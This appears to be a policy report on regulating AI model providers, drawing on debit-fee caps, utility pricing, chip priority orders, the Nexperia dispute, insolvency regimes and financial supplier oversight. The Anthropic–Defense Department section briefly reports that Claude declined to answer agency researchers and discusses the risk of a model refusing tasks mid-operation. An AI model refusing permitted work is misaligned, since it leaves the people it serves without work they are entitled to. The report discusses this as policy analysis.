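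The large banks recovered 42% of the loss from their own customers. The share of basic current accounts that were free fell from 61% to 28%, and the average monthly fee rose from $3.07 to $5.92. Poorer customers paid most of this because they could not keep enough money in their accounts to avoid the fee. When Mukharlyamov and Sarin repeated the comparison at other asset sizes, where the rule made no difference, they found no change in account fees. Other banking reforms of the period are therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

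To find out whether merchants cut their prices, they studied petrol stations, which sell a standard product and set prices locally. They matched areas where merchants saved a lot with similar areas where merchants saved little. In the first six months, prices fell only where the savings were large, and the stations passed on at most 28% of what they saved. Applying that upper limit to all merchants gives these annual gains and losses, in billions of dollars:

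| | Banks | Merchants | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange fees | −5.5 | +5.5 | |
| Account fees | +2.3 | | −2.3 |
| Shop prices | | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| **Net** | **−3.2** | **+4.0** | **−0.8** |

The finding on account fees is the better supported of the two. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Researchers* (2017) describes a separate study by two Federal Reserve economists, who estimated that 65.2% of accounts at the covered banks would have been free without the cap, when only 30% actually were. The journal's publisher represents banks, which oppose the cap, but the researchers worked for the Fed, which set it. If anything, comparing covered and exempt banks understates the effect, because exempt banks also adjusted their prices after their larger competitors did.

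Researchers disagree much more about shop prices. In a survey a year after the cap began, 1.2% of merchants said they had passed on savings, 21.6% had raised prices and 77.2% had changed nothing, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Unanticipated Costs and Consequences of Federal Reserve Regulation of Debit Card* (2025). At the other extreme, the National Restaurant Association's *Just the Facts on CCCA* says 70% of savings were passed on. The association's members pay the fees and want Congress to extend competition rules to credit cards.

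The survey is weak evidence because the saving is so small, at 19 cents on $38, or 0.5%. If a third of a shop's sales are on covered debit cards, passing on the full saving would lower its prices by about 0.17%, or 17 cents on a $100 basket. A shop that raised its prices by 2% instead of 2.17% would have passed on the full saving and would still tell a surveyor that prices had gone up.

In *Who Pays for Payments?*, Egan, Matvos and colleagues (2026) used payment records from about a million merchants and reached a different view of who benefited. According to the NBER's summary of the study, *Who Ultimately Pays Credit Card Interchange Fees?* (2026), the debit cap mainly helped credit card users, who paid lower shop prices and kept their rewards. Customers with debit cards from large banks lost about $9.6 billion in rewards and free accounts. This calculation assumes that merchants pass fees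 on, which Mukharlyamov and Sarin doubt. But both studies found that debit customers of large banks, whom the cap should have helped as shoppers, ended up worse off.

Merchants may not have kept their gains either. The published version of *Price regulation in two-sided markets* (Mukharlyamov and Sarin, 2025) concludes that customers took up credit cards faster after the cap. Those cards carry higher fees, which the law does not limit, so the shift probably reduced merchants' savings and may have eliminated them.

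*Interchange Fees in Payment Networks* (Hunt, Serfes and Zhang, 2026) uses a model of a single card network to show that a modest cap on interchange fees can increase card rewards, although banks often argue that any cap must reduce them. Rewards can rise if shoppers buy nearly as much when prices rise, because under the cap the network earns more by adding transactions than by protecting its margin on each one. If shoppers are more sensitive to price, rewards fall. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to predict a cap's side effects from the industry's account alone.

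### Fees outside the cap

The European caps also moved money to companies that the EU had not meant to help. Copenhagen Economics' *Study on the application of the Interchange Fee Regulation*, commissioned by the European Commission, found that annual interchange fees fell by about €2.68 billion between 2015 and 2017, while merchants' total charges fell by only €1.2 billion. According to Commission figures reported by Digital Transactions, issuing banks lost €2.95 billion a year, including higher network fees, while merchants gained €1.2 billion, acquirers €1.2 billion and the international networks €550 million.

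According to the law firm Proskauer, the Commission expected merchants to pass on 66–72% of their savings to shoppers in the longer run. Agence Europe's *Regulation capping interchange fees fulfils its objectives according to Commission* puts the long-term benefit to consumers at €864 million to €1.93 billion. These figures are 72% of €1.2 billion and €2.68 billion respectively. The higher figure therefore seems to depend on acquirers eventually passing on all their savings, which they had not done by 2017.

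Retailers were less satisfied. EuroCommerce's *Benefit of interchange fee regulation now nullified by fee increases* (2020) claimed that increases in other card fees had cancelled out all the benefits of the regulation. EuroCommerce represents retailers and commissioned its own consultants, but it also examined later years than the Commission did, so both accounts could be roughly right for the years they cover.

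The UK evidence supports the retailers' claim that fees have risen. The Payment Systems Regulator found in 2025 that acquirers were paying Visa and Mastercard at least a quarter more in core scheme and processing fees than in 2017, which added £170 million or more to businesses' annual costs. These fees were never capped, and the regulator's final decision of July 2026, in *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2026), requires clearer pricing information and better governance of pricing decisions but sets no cap.

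Another British case shows that the interchange caps themselves had been holding fees down. After the UK left the EU, the caps stopped covering some payments between the two, and Visa and Mastercard raised the fees on those payments fivefold, FF News reports.

A regulator that caps one fee therefore has to watch the customer's total bill. A model provider with a capped API price could charge more for fine-tuning, faster responses or support. Like the American banks, it could also recover the money from a different group, for example by raising chatbot subscription prices or reducing free use.

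### American disputes in late 2026

On 26 October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve had set the debit cap unlawfully. The court agreed with Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, that the cap was too high because it covered costs that Congress had told the Federal Reserve to ignore. National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Invalidates Federal Reserve’s 21-Cent Debit Card Interchange Fee Cap* explains that the law allows only the "incremental" cost of a particular transaction, which the court took to mean the cost of processing one more.

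A bank that buys fraud-detection software for a fixed sum cannot count the cost, because it is the same for one payment or a million, but it can count the cost of the same service if it pays an outside company for each payment checked. This rule could encourage banks to outsource work that they could do more cheaply themselves.

The old cap still applies. The parties have 45 days, until 10 December, to ask for a rehearing, and the ruling normally takes effect a week after that deadline or after the court refuses (ConsumerAffairs, *Court strikes down debit-card swipe-fee cap, opening door to lower merchant costs*). The Federal Reserve then has to write a new rule. It may use average variable cost as an approximation (National Law Review, *Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Reserve’s Debit-Card Interchange Fee Cap*). It had already proposed a lower cap of 14.4 cents plus 0.04%, with 1.3 cents for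 fraud prevention, which would allow 17.7 cents on a $50 purchase. But a court in Kentucky upheld the existing rule in 2025, and if a second appeals court agrees with the Kentucky court, the dispute could reach the Supreme Court (Cato Institute, *It’s Time to Get Rid of Debit Fee Price Controls*).

Merchants began a separate lawsuit over credit card fees in 2005. Interchange averaged 2.36% across cards in 2025. Visa and Mastercard have agreed to lower it by 0.1 percentage points for five years and to cap it at 1.25% on standard consumer cards for eight years. The deal would also let merchants refuse premium cards while accepting standard ones. At a hearing on 16 November, Judge Brian Cogan did not say whether he would approve it. Infobae's *Visa y Mastercard buscan que un juez apruebe un acuerdo* (2026) reports opponents' argument that few merchants could afford to refuse rewards cards, because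 they account for over 90% of card spending. The opponents also warn that the networks could raise their own fees, which the agreement does not limit.

### Prices based on cost

The court's distinction between fixed and incremental costs matters even more for models, because so much of a model's cost is training. Regulators of electricity and water companies normally allow both kinds. They calculate the revenue a company may collect in a year as

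allowed revenue = running cost + depreciation + (rate of return × capital not yet recovered).

Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. The rate of return pays investors for the money still tied up in the asset. The price is the allowed revenue divided by expected sales.

Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and $4 billion a year to run, handles 2,000 trillion tokens a year, and is allowed a 10% return by the regulator. If its useful life is one year, depreciation is $6 billion and the return is $0.6 billion, so allowed revenue is $10.6 billion, or $5.30 per million tokens. If its useful life is three years, depreciation falls to $2 billion a year, first-year revenue to $6.6 billion and the price to $3.30. If the regulator allowed only incremental costs, as the American debit law does, and all running costs varied with use, the price would be $2.00 and the provider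 would never recover the cost of training.

The regulated price of a foundation model depends largely on a guess about how long the model will last, because a competitor can make it obsolete within months. Power stations, by contrast, run for decades, and engineers know roughly how many.

The saving from a longer life can also be temporary. Suppose the provider trains a new $6 billion model every year and total use and running costs stay the same. With a three-year life, customers in the second year pay for parts of two models, and the price rises to $4.50. From the third year they pay for parts of three. Depreciation is then $6 billion, the return on $12 billion of unrecovered capital is $1.2 billion, and the price is $5.60. That is 30 cents more than with a one-year life, because customers pay a return on the same money for longer.

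Before setting a price, the regulator would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and how to divide training costs between the provider's own products and its outside customers. If one training run in four fails, each usable model costs $8 billion on average, and the price for a model with a one-year life becomes $6.40 per million tokens. If half the tokens go to the provider's own chatbot, the provider could try to charge the whole training cost to its outside customers, who would then pay $8.60 instead of $5.30. Dividing the cost by tokens would prevent this, but a provider could argue that its chatbot should bear less because it earns less per token.

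Cost-based pricing also weakens the incentive to be economical. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a regulated company will tend to use too much capital if the regulator allows it a higher return than its investors require. If investors would accept 7% and the regulator allows 10%, every extra $1 billion of approved capital earns the owners $30 million a year more than they require, whether or not the capital is useful. A model provider could respond with larger training runs or more chips than its customers need. If the regulator set the return too low, the provider would invest too little.

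Utility regulators try to prevent waste by refusing to count imprudent investments when they set prices. They can compare a proposed water main with thousands of others. Judging whether a $6 billion training run was prudent would be much harder, since even the developers don't know exactly what a model can do until they have trained it.

British regulators took another approach when the government privatised British Telecom in 1984. They let its prices rise each year by inflation minus a fixed percentage, initially 3%. If the company cut its costs faster than that, it kept the difference until the next review. This rewards efficiency, but the regulator has to predict how fast costs will fall.

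### Falling model prices

For models, that prediction could easily be wrong by tens of percentage points a year. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than 50 cents in early 2026, an average fall of about 74% a year. If the $5.30 price had been set as a cap and prices had then fallen at that rate, the going price a year later would have been $1.38, and the cap would have had no effect.

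A regulator that built such a fall into the formula would instead risk setting the cap below the provider's costs. If it required prices to halve each year and costs fell by only 20%, the cap would drop from $5.30 to $2.65 while costs were still $4.24, and the provider would lose money on every sale.

The median is also a poor guide to what any particular deployer pays. It gives a rarely used model as much weight as a popular one, and it falls whenever someone launches another small, cheap model. In the same data, prices ranged from 1 cent to $150 per million input tokens, and the prices of flagship models changed very differently from those of economy models. If a provider has power over prices, that power is most likely to be at the top of this range, where the median is least informative.

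Quality at a fixed price is a better measure. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on what teachers need to know about teaching. The best accuracy available for 10 cents per million tokens rose from 50% in April 2024 to 82% in June 2025. By then, an open-weight model priced at 3.5 cents per million tokens nearly matched the best model of April 2024, which cost more than 400 times as much. These price drops do little for deployers that need the newest model.

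A cap on the price per token also doesn't limit the price of an answer. Suppose a cap of $3.30 per million tokens applies to a model that uses 1,000 tokens per answer, so each answer costs a third of a cent. If the next version reasons at greater length and uses 3,000 tokens, each answer costs about a cent and the provider still complies with the cap. The extra reasoning may or may not improve the answer. A regulator would do better to track the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard.

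A general cap on model prices therefore looks like a poor idea while several providers compete and prices for a given quality keep falling. It would probably be either too high to matter or low enough to discourage training. A cap that is too high may even do harm, since American debit networks ended up charging the maximum on small purchases. A few large model providers could also set their prices at a published maximum.

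The case for intervention is stronger when a provider raises the price of a model that customers already depend on. The bank in the earlier switching example pays $360,000 a year and would spend about $340,000 to leave. If it expected to use a replacement for two years, its provider could raise the price by up to 47% before the bank would save money by switching to an equally good competitor at the old price. A falling market price therefore doesn't help the bank much.

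A narrower rule could deal with this by letting a designated provider charge what it liked for a new version, but requiring it to give customers, say, 12 months' notice before raising the price of a version in critical use. The regulator would not need to estimate training costs or useful lives. The rule would need an exception for sharp increases in the cost of electricity or chips. It would also need a matching limit on early retirement, because otherwise the provider could withdraw the old version and sell its replacement at the higher price. Providers might set higher launch prices to compensate, but at launch customers have not yet built anything on the new version and can still choose a competitor's.

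## Keeping supply going through shortage, insolvency or a government order

Engineers can usually repair a technical outage within a day, and an access duty can stop a provider from refusing to supply a competitor. But price limits and access duties do little to keep a deployer supplied when there are too few chips for everyone, when the provider cannot pay its computing bill, or when a government has ordered it to stop. Governments have other powers for these cases, most of them designed for factories and payment systems.

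### Putting essential orders first

In a shortage, a government can decide who is supplied first by giving some orders a priority rating, which requires the supplier to accept them and fill them before its other orders. The longest-running system of this kind is the American one, under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act use two ratings, DX and DO. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. The supplier must put the same rating on its own orders for parts, so the priority passes up the supply chain. It may not charge extra for a rated order, and the Act protects it from damages claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

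The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, many of them for equipment that contains chips. But the US government did not use rated orders to get chips to carmakers during the 2021 shortage. It asked companies for data on their stocks, and the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she could use the Defense Production Act to compel answers. More than 150 companies replied. The typical buyer's stock of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. Rated orders would have taken chips from other buyers without adding any, because a new batch takes about three months to make.

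The EU Chips Act of 2023 grants similar powers, but only in a declared crisis. Once the member states' governments activate the crisis stage, the European Commission can demand information from chip companies, buy chips on behalf of several countries and issue priority-rated orders for critical sectors such as health care. The orders bind plants with a special status under the Act and companies that accepted the duty in return for public money. A company receives a fair price and can object that it lacks the capacity.

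The United States has also attached conditions to subsidies. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion for chip factories, the Commerce Department had to favour applicants that would give the country a secure supply for defence, critical infrastructure and manufacturing. Congress reserved $2 billion for the older types of chip that carmakers use. Companies that took the money had to limit their expansion in China for ten years or risk repaying all of it. These conditions mostly affect where companies build and what they make, and do little to settle who gets chips first in a shortage. Governments can also bargain them away. When the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, it dropped its right to reclaim $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid the company.

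Model providers now contribute to such shortages and also face them. Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reports that suppliers are moving capacity from car chips to AI data centres. Providers themselves run short of computing power. They could apply a priority rating much faster than a chip factory can, because software can reorder requests within minutes.

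Suppose a provider normally handles 100 million requests an hour and loses 40% of its capacity. Hospitals, payment firms and other essential deployers need 15 million. If everyone takes the same cut, each deployer gets 60% of what it needs. If a priority list puts essential deployers first, they get everything they need and the others get 45 million of the 85 million they need, or 53%, which is only slightly less than with equal cuts. But if officials add to the list until the deployers on it need 70 million, even those get only 86% and everyone else gets nothing. The list therefore has to be short, and it should name tasks rather than organizations, so that a hospital's triage tool gets priority but its newsletter doesn't.

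### Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple parts that cost a cent or two and go into airbags, window lifters and engine controls. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. According to Industriemagazin's *Nexperia-Krise*, Nexperia's Hamburg plant makes about 100 billion chips a year, but the company traditionally sent them to China for packaging, which puts each chip into its case.

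On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister intervened at Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the country had not used since that year. The minister believed that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving technology, money and other assets to a foreign company (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025*, 2025). The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). It could last a year at most (Loyens & Loeff, *Government intervention*). Separately, some of Nexperia's board members went to a court in Amsterdam, which suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

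China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and carmakers began to run out of parts within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico that can build 200,000 cars a year. It estimated that chip shortages would reduce its profit by about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) and its North American sales by 110,000 cars in the year to March 2026, according to SemiMedia. Honda also cut its forecast of worldwide sales by 280,000 cars, but Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributes this partly to weak demand in Asia. Honda reported that its North American output in November 2025 was 61% lower than a year earlier. The parts supplier Bosch put workers at one German plant on reduced hours.

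The EU did not activate the crisis stage of its Chips Act, and priority-rated orders would have achieved little. The Hamburg factory was still making chips, but no European order could compel a plant in China to package them.

China eased the block after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order as a goodwill gesture. But the court's measures stayed in force, and the two halves of the company had stopped cooperating. According to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, the Chinese unit complained that head office had stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs that carry unfinished chips, while head office accused the unit of ignoring instructions. Some customers bought wafers in Hamburg, shipped them to China themselves and collected the finished chips. Sims reports in *Honda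 briefly shut downs factories as Nexperia chip feud isn't over yet* that Honda planned further stoppages in Japan and China around the new year, probably for the same reason.

A year later the dispute is still in court. On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines for disobeying that Wingtech says could reach €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are looking for new investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, and calls this expropriation. The officials deny seeking to split Nexperia but accept that its Chinese subsidiaries have in effect already separated from it.

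Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, although its revenue hardly changed, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026, and it has said it may bring a claim under an investment treaty, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Nexperia is now adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

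It is hard to judge whether the Dutch minister was right to act. The Hamburg plant and its expertise are still in Europe, and some of that might have left without the order. Nexperia was facing American restrictions because of its Chinese owner, so some disruption was likely even if the minister had done nothing. But using a law meant to keep goods available set off a shortage, because the minister controlled the head office while China controlled the chip packaging. A government that took over a model provider's local subsidiary could similarly find that it controlled a sales office but not the model.

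### The US Defense Department and Anthropic

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company with tools in classified government work. Its contract, worth up to $200 million, barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026 the department insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

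Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Within days, on 27 February, President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

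Because Hegseth did not carry out the first threat, no court has decided whether the Defense Production Act can force a provider to change its terms of use. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms and that a Claude without them was a product it did not supply. But the Commerce Department can override both grounds, so the argument might have failed.

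Hegseth based the supply-chain label on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that planning to compel a company to supply its products implies that it is essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat. She also set aside orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

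Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the law as not requiring hostile intent. It was enough that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation. The government had shown that Claude once declined to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

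Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, contractors that use Claude in government work face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A software company that built on Claude and sells to the Defense Department has to replace the model in that work, even though it had no part in the dispute.

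The dispute also produced unusually good evidence on how long a large deployer needs to change models. Hegseth allowed six months. By June the department had completed about two thirds of the move, and by 10 September about 90%, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael. It announced that it had finished on 5 October, just over seven months after the order. Accounts differ on the hardest part, a data platform called Maven that Palantir runs. Michael said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that Maven had moved months earlier. Several people told the BBC that Claude was still part of it, and Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such models "are not just plug and play" (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

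Seven months is probably fast for replacing the model in a system this complicated. The department had a deadline from its head, a large budget and several providers eager to replace Anthropic. It could also keep using Claude until the new models were ready, which deployers may be unable to do if their provider fails. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute.

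### Models that cannot cross a border

Governments can also cut off foreign deployers through export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

China published its own draft export rules in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the rules cover 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreign customers could still use it through a website, an app or an API. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports. China's commerce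 ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

If a European bank keeps a Chinese open-weight model as its backup, the exemption protects the copy it already has, but the next version may need a licence. A bank that uses the same developer's API would keep its access under the draft, but the Chinese government could order the developer to switch off the computers that run the API.

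European authorities have the reverse problem with American models that developers release only to selected users, such as Claude Mythos Preview. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, though this power may not cover a model that the developer has not released in the EU. Nor does the power entitle a European bank or cyber-defence agency to use the model. Authorities that want such a model for their own defenders have to ask the developer, and possibly the US government. An EU designation would not change this unless it required the developer to provide access, and even then an American export order could prevent the developer from complying.

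### When the provider runs out of money

In an ordinary insolvency, the person running the failed company works for its creditors and may shut down a service that loses money. UK law makes an exception for major payment systems. If an operator becomes insolvent, the Bank of England can ask a court for a special administration, in which the administrator must put keeping the system running ahead of creditors' interests. Suppliers generally cannot cut off the operator over old debts as long as the administrator pays for new supplies. The Treasury can also lend the operator money.

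This regime has not had a real test with a major payment system, but the UK has used a similar one for energy. When Bulb, a supplier with about 1.5 million customers, failed in November 2021, a special administrator kept their gas and electricity on for 13 months until a competitor, Octopus, took over. The government lent around £3 billion to pay for it, at a time of very high energy prices, and later recovered most of the money.

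The international principles that set the two-hour recovery aim also require a payment system's operator to plan for recovery or an orderly wind-down, and to hold enough liquid assets, funded by its shareholders, to cover at least six months of operating expenses. The UK's rules for critical third parties require a plan for ending systemic services but don't require such a reserve.

**Who pays for computing.** An administrator of a failed model provider could stop all training on the first day, leaving only the cost of answering requests. Based on the Tom's Hardware estimates, that cost was about $400 million a month for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. At that rate, nine months would cost $3.6 billion, which customers' payments could cover several times over if most customers stayed.

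The difficulty is the provider's long contracts for chips and cloud capacity, which may have caused its failure. The administrator would need to keep the small part of that capacity that the API uses and get out of the rest. But a cloud company that sells competing models, as Amazon and Google do, might gain more by letting the service end and winning its customers. The provider's cloud contracts should therefore guarantee from the start a minimum amount of computing at the existing price during an administration.

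**A cash example.** Take Tern, the invented provider from the section on designation. Suppose that it costs €30 million a month to run the model versions that banks use for critical functions, and that the slowest bank needs nine months to move. The simplest estimate is

cash needed = monthly running cost × months needed = €30 million × 9 = €270 million.

A six-month reserve like that of a payment system would hold €180 million and leave the slowest bank three months short.

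That estimate assumes that nobody pays for the service. Suppose instead that the banks' payments start at €40 million a month and fall steadily to zero over nine months as the banks leave. Half of the running cost falls as use falls, and the other half, such as a minimum number of chips and the security staff, stays the same. Over the nine months, Tern would receive €180 million and spend €202.5 million.

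| Case | Cash needed |
|---|---|
| Customers pay nothing | €270 million |
| Customers pay, but creditors take the surplus from the early months | €40.5 million |
| Customers pay, and the early surplus stays with the service | €22.5 million |

Tern would have a surplus of €18 million over roughly the first three and a half months and a shortfall of €40.5 million afterwards. Special administration would let the administrator keep the surplus for the later months, when only the banks slowest to leave would remain. But customers' payments are hard to predict in a crisis. If most banks left in the first month, the reserve needed would be much closer to the highest figure in the table, so a regulator should set it well above the lowest.

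A supplier could place a model's weights in escrow, where an independent custodian holds a copy and hands it over when an agreed event occurs, such as insolvency. Software buyers have used escrow for source code for decades. To run the model, a successor would also need its software, settings and safety filters, the right kind of chips, and engineers who know how the parts fit together. A custodian that stored the weights but had no computers to run them could not restore a payment-screening model in a day, and probably not in a month.

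A cloud company that already resells the model is a much better candidate to keep it running. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, AWS runs other developers' models there from copies in accounts that AWS operates and the developers cannot enter. AWS could presumably keep a version running after the developer failed, if its contract gave it that right. The regulator's most useful step would then be to require that right, with a fee to the insolvent company so that creditors don't lose the value of the model. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep using intellectual property it licensed from a firm that later goes bankrupt, but an ordinary API customer has bought only the model's answers and has no licence to the weights.

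Escrow creates risks too. Each extra copy is another target for thieves, and there may be nobody left who can fix newly discovered security flaws. For a model with dangerous abilities, the custodian would need protection as good as the developer's. It makes sense to limit escrow to versions in critical use, require a yearly test in which the successor actually serves requests, and end the arrangement after a fixed period, such as 12 months.

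A special administration works only where the court has authority over the company, and a UK court would have little over an American parent. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating and drop burdensome contracts. That might well be enough to keep supply going, but the law gives creditors priority. Countries other than the US would have to rely on commitments they obtained when they designated the supplier, especially the cloud company's right to continue service and a reserve held within their borders.

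### Rescue and political pressure

Critics worry that continuity guarantees will lead people to expect a government rescue. If lenders believe that the state will never let a provider fail, they charge it less interest and it takes more risk. Suppose a provider owes $20 billion and has a 5% chance each year of failing and repaying nothing. Lenders would want an extra 5% a year, or $1 billion, to cover this risk. If they expected the government to save them in half of such cases, they would need only $500 million. The provider would then save $500 million a year, and its smaller competitors wouldn't. Deployers may also become careless, because a bank that counts on the government to keep a model running has less reason to test a second one.

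A guarantee for the service need not protect the people who financed the company. In a special administration, shareholders can lose everything and lenders have to wait, while customers get a fixed time to leave. The government has to fund at most a few months of running costs, most of which the reserve should cover, so the size of the company's debts matters much less to it. The government could still come under pressure to extend the period if many deployers were not ready. Publishing the end date at the start, and requiring critical deployers to show that they could meet it, would make an extension harder to ask for. Even with both measures, a government might still rescue the company, particularly if the country depended on it for defence.

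The other objection is that a government can use powers over supply for political ends. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, which makes this objection hard to dismiss. China also ended its block on Nexperia's exports as part of a trade deal. An authority that can prioritize some orders could reward deployers that support the government, or demand that a provider drop a safety restriction on the grounds that continuity of supply requires it.

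The appeals court accepted the military's legitimate concern that a commander cannot depend on a model that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. But the department solved this problem by moving to other providers, which took seven months and did not require Anthropic to change its product. Where substitutes exist, a government rarely needs to compel supply for longer than it takes to switch.

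A continuity power could let an independent authority order a provider to keep supplying an existing version to existing critical customers, on the provider's published terms, for up to nine months. The authority could not change the terms of use, demand a retrained model or order supply for a use the provider already prohibits. It would have to publish its reasons unless secrecy was essential, and a court could review the order within days. The agency that buys the model should never issue the order, to avoid repeating the Defense Department's dual role as Anthropic's customer and the authority that labelled the company a risk.

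## Supervising providers and checking whether the duties work

A duty to keep a model running or to treat competitors fairly has little effect if nobody outside the provider can check whether it complies. Direct oversight of financial firms' technology suppliers is new in the EU and the UK, but US regulators have examined banks' suppliers since the 1960s, and central banks have jointly overseen the SWIFT messaging network since the 1990s.

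### Powers in the EU and the UK

Under DORA, one of the three European authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. The role goes to the authority responsible for the customers with the most assets. PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the banking authority leads for all 19 suppliers. A joint examination team does the daily work, with staff from the European authorities and from the national regulators of the firms that use the supplier. The team can demand documents, question employees and inspect premises. It can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object. From 2026 the suppliers pay for this work in proportion to their turnover, with a minimum of €50,000 a year.

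The lead overseer can only make recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't. If the supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, the overseer can impose a periodic penalty payment of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover per day, for at most six months. The maximum total is about 0.5% of a year's turnover, or $230 million for a company with Anthropic's mid-2026 revenue of about $46 billion a year. Rejecting a recommendation does not trigger the penalty. The overseer can publicly criticise a supplier that does so, and national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend the service or end the contract. But if the banks need nine months to replace a model, such an order would cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

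In the UK, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee suppliers jointly and can give them binding directions. They can also order a skilled-person review, in which the supplier pays for an independent expert to examine a question the regulators choose. The regulators can question the supplier about its self-assessment at the annual review meeting. They cannot fine a supplier, but they can censure it publicly and restrict or ban its sales to financial firms.

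Five of the nine suppliers designated in the UK are also on the EU's list. Muvija M and Young (2026), in *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, report that British and European regulators signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2026 to cooperate on oversight. Such an agreement can stop the two sides' regulators from asking for the same documents, but it would not settle a dispute in which one wanted a provider to keep an old model version running and the other wanted it withdrawn.

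The European authorities had set up their examination teams by the end of 2025 and drafted plans for 2026, according to PwC Legal. The results of this first round are not public, and neither are the interim self-assessments that the first four UK suppliers had to submit in October.

### SWIFT and American supplier examinations

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member institutions, carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 institutions but does not hold or transfer money. The National Bank of Belgium has led its oversight since 1998, together with the other central banks of the G10, a group of large economies. The central banks set expectations for risk management, security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users, and have relied mainly on persuasion to get SWIFT to meet them. Persuasion is easier when the same authorities supervise the banks that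 own the company, and a model provider's investors have no such reason to cooperate.

In February 2016 thieves broke into Bangladesh Bank's computers and used its connection to SWIFT to steal $81 million from its account in New York. SWIFT's overseers did not supervise customers' computers. SWIFT responded by setting mandatory security controls for its customers, who must report every year whether they comply. Supervision of a model provider would similarly miss a deployer that gave a sound model too much control over its payments.

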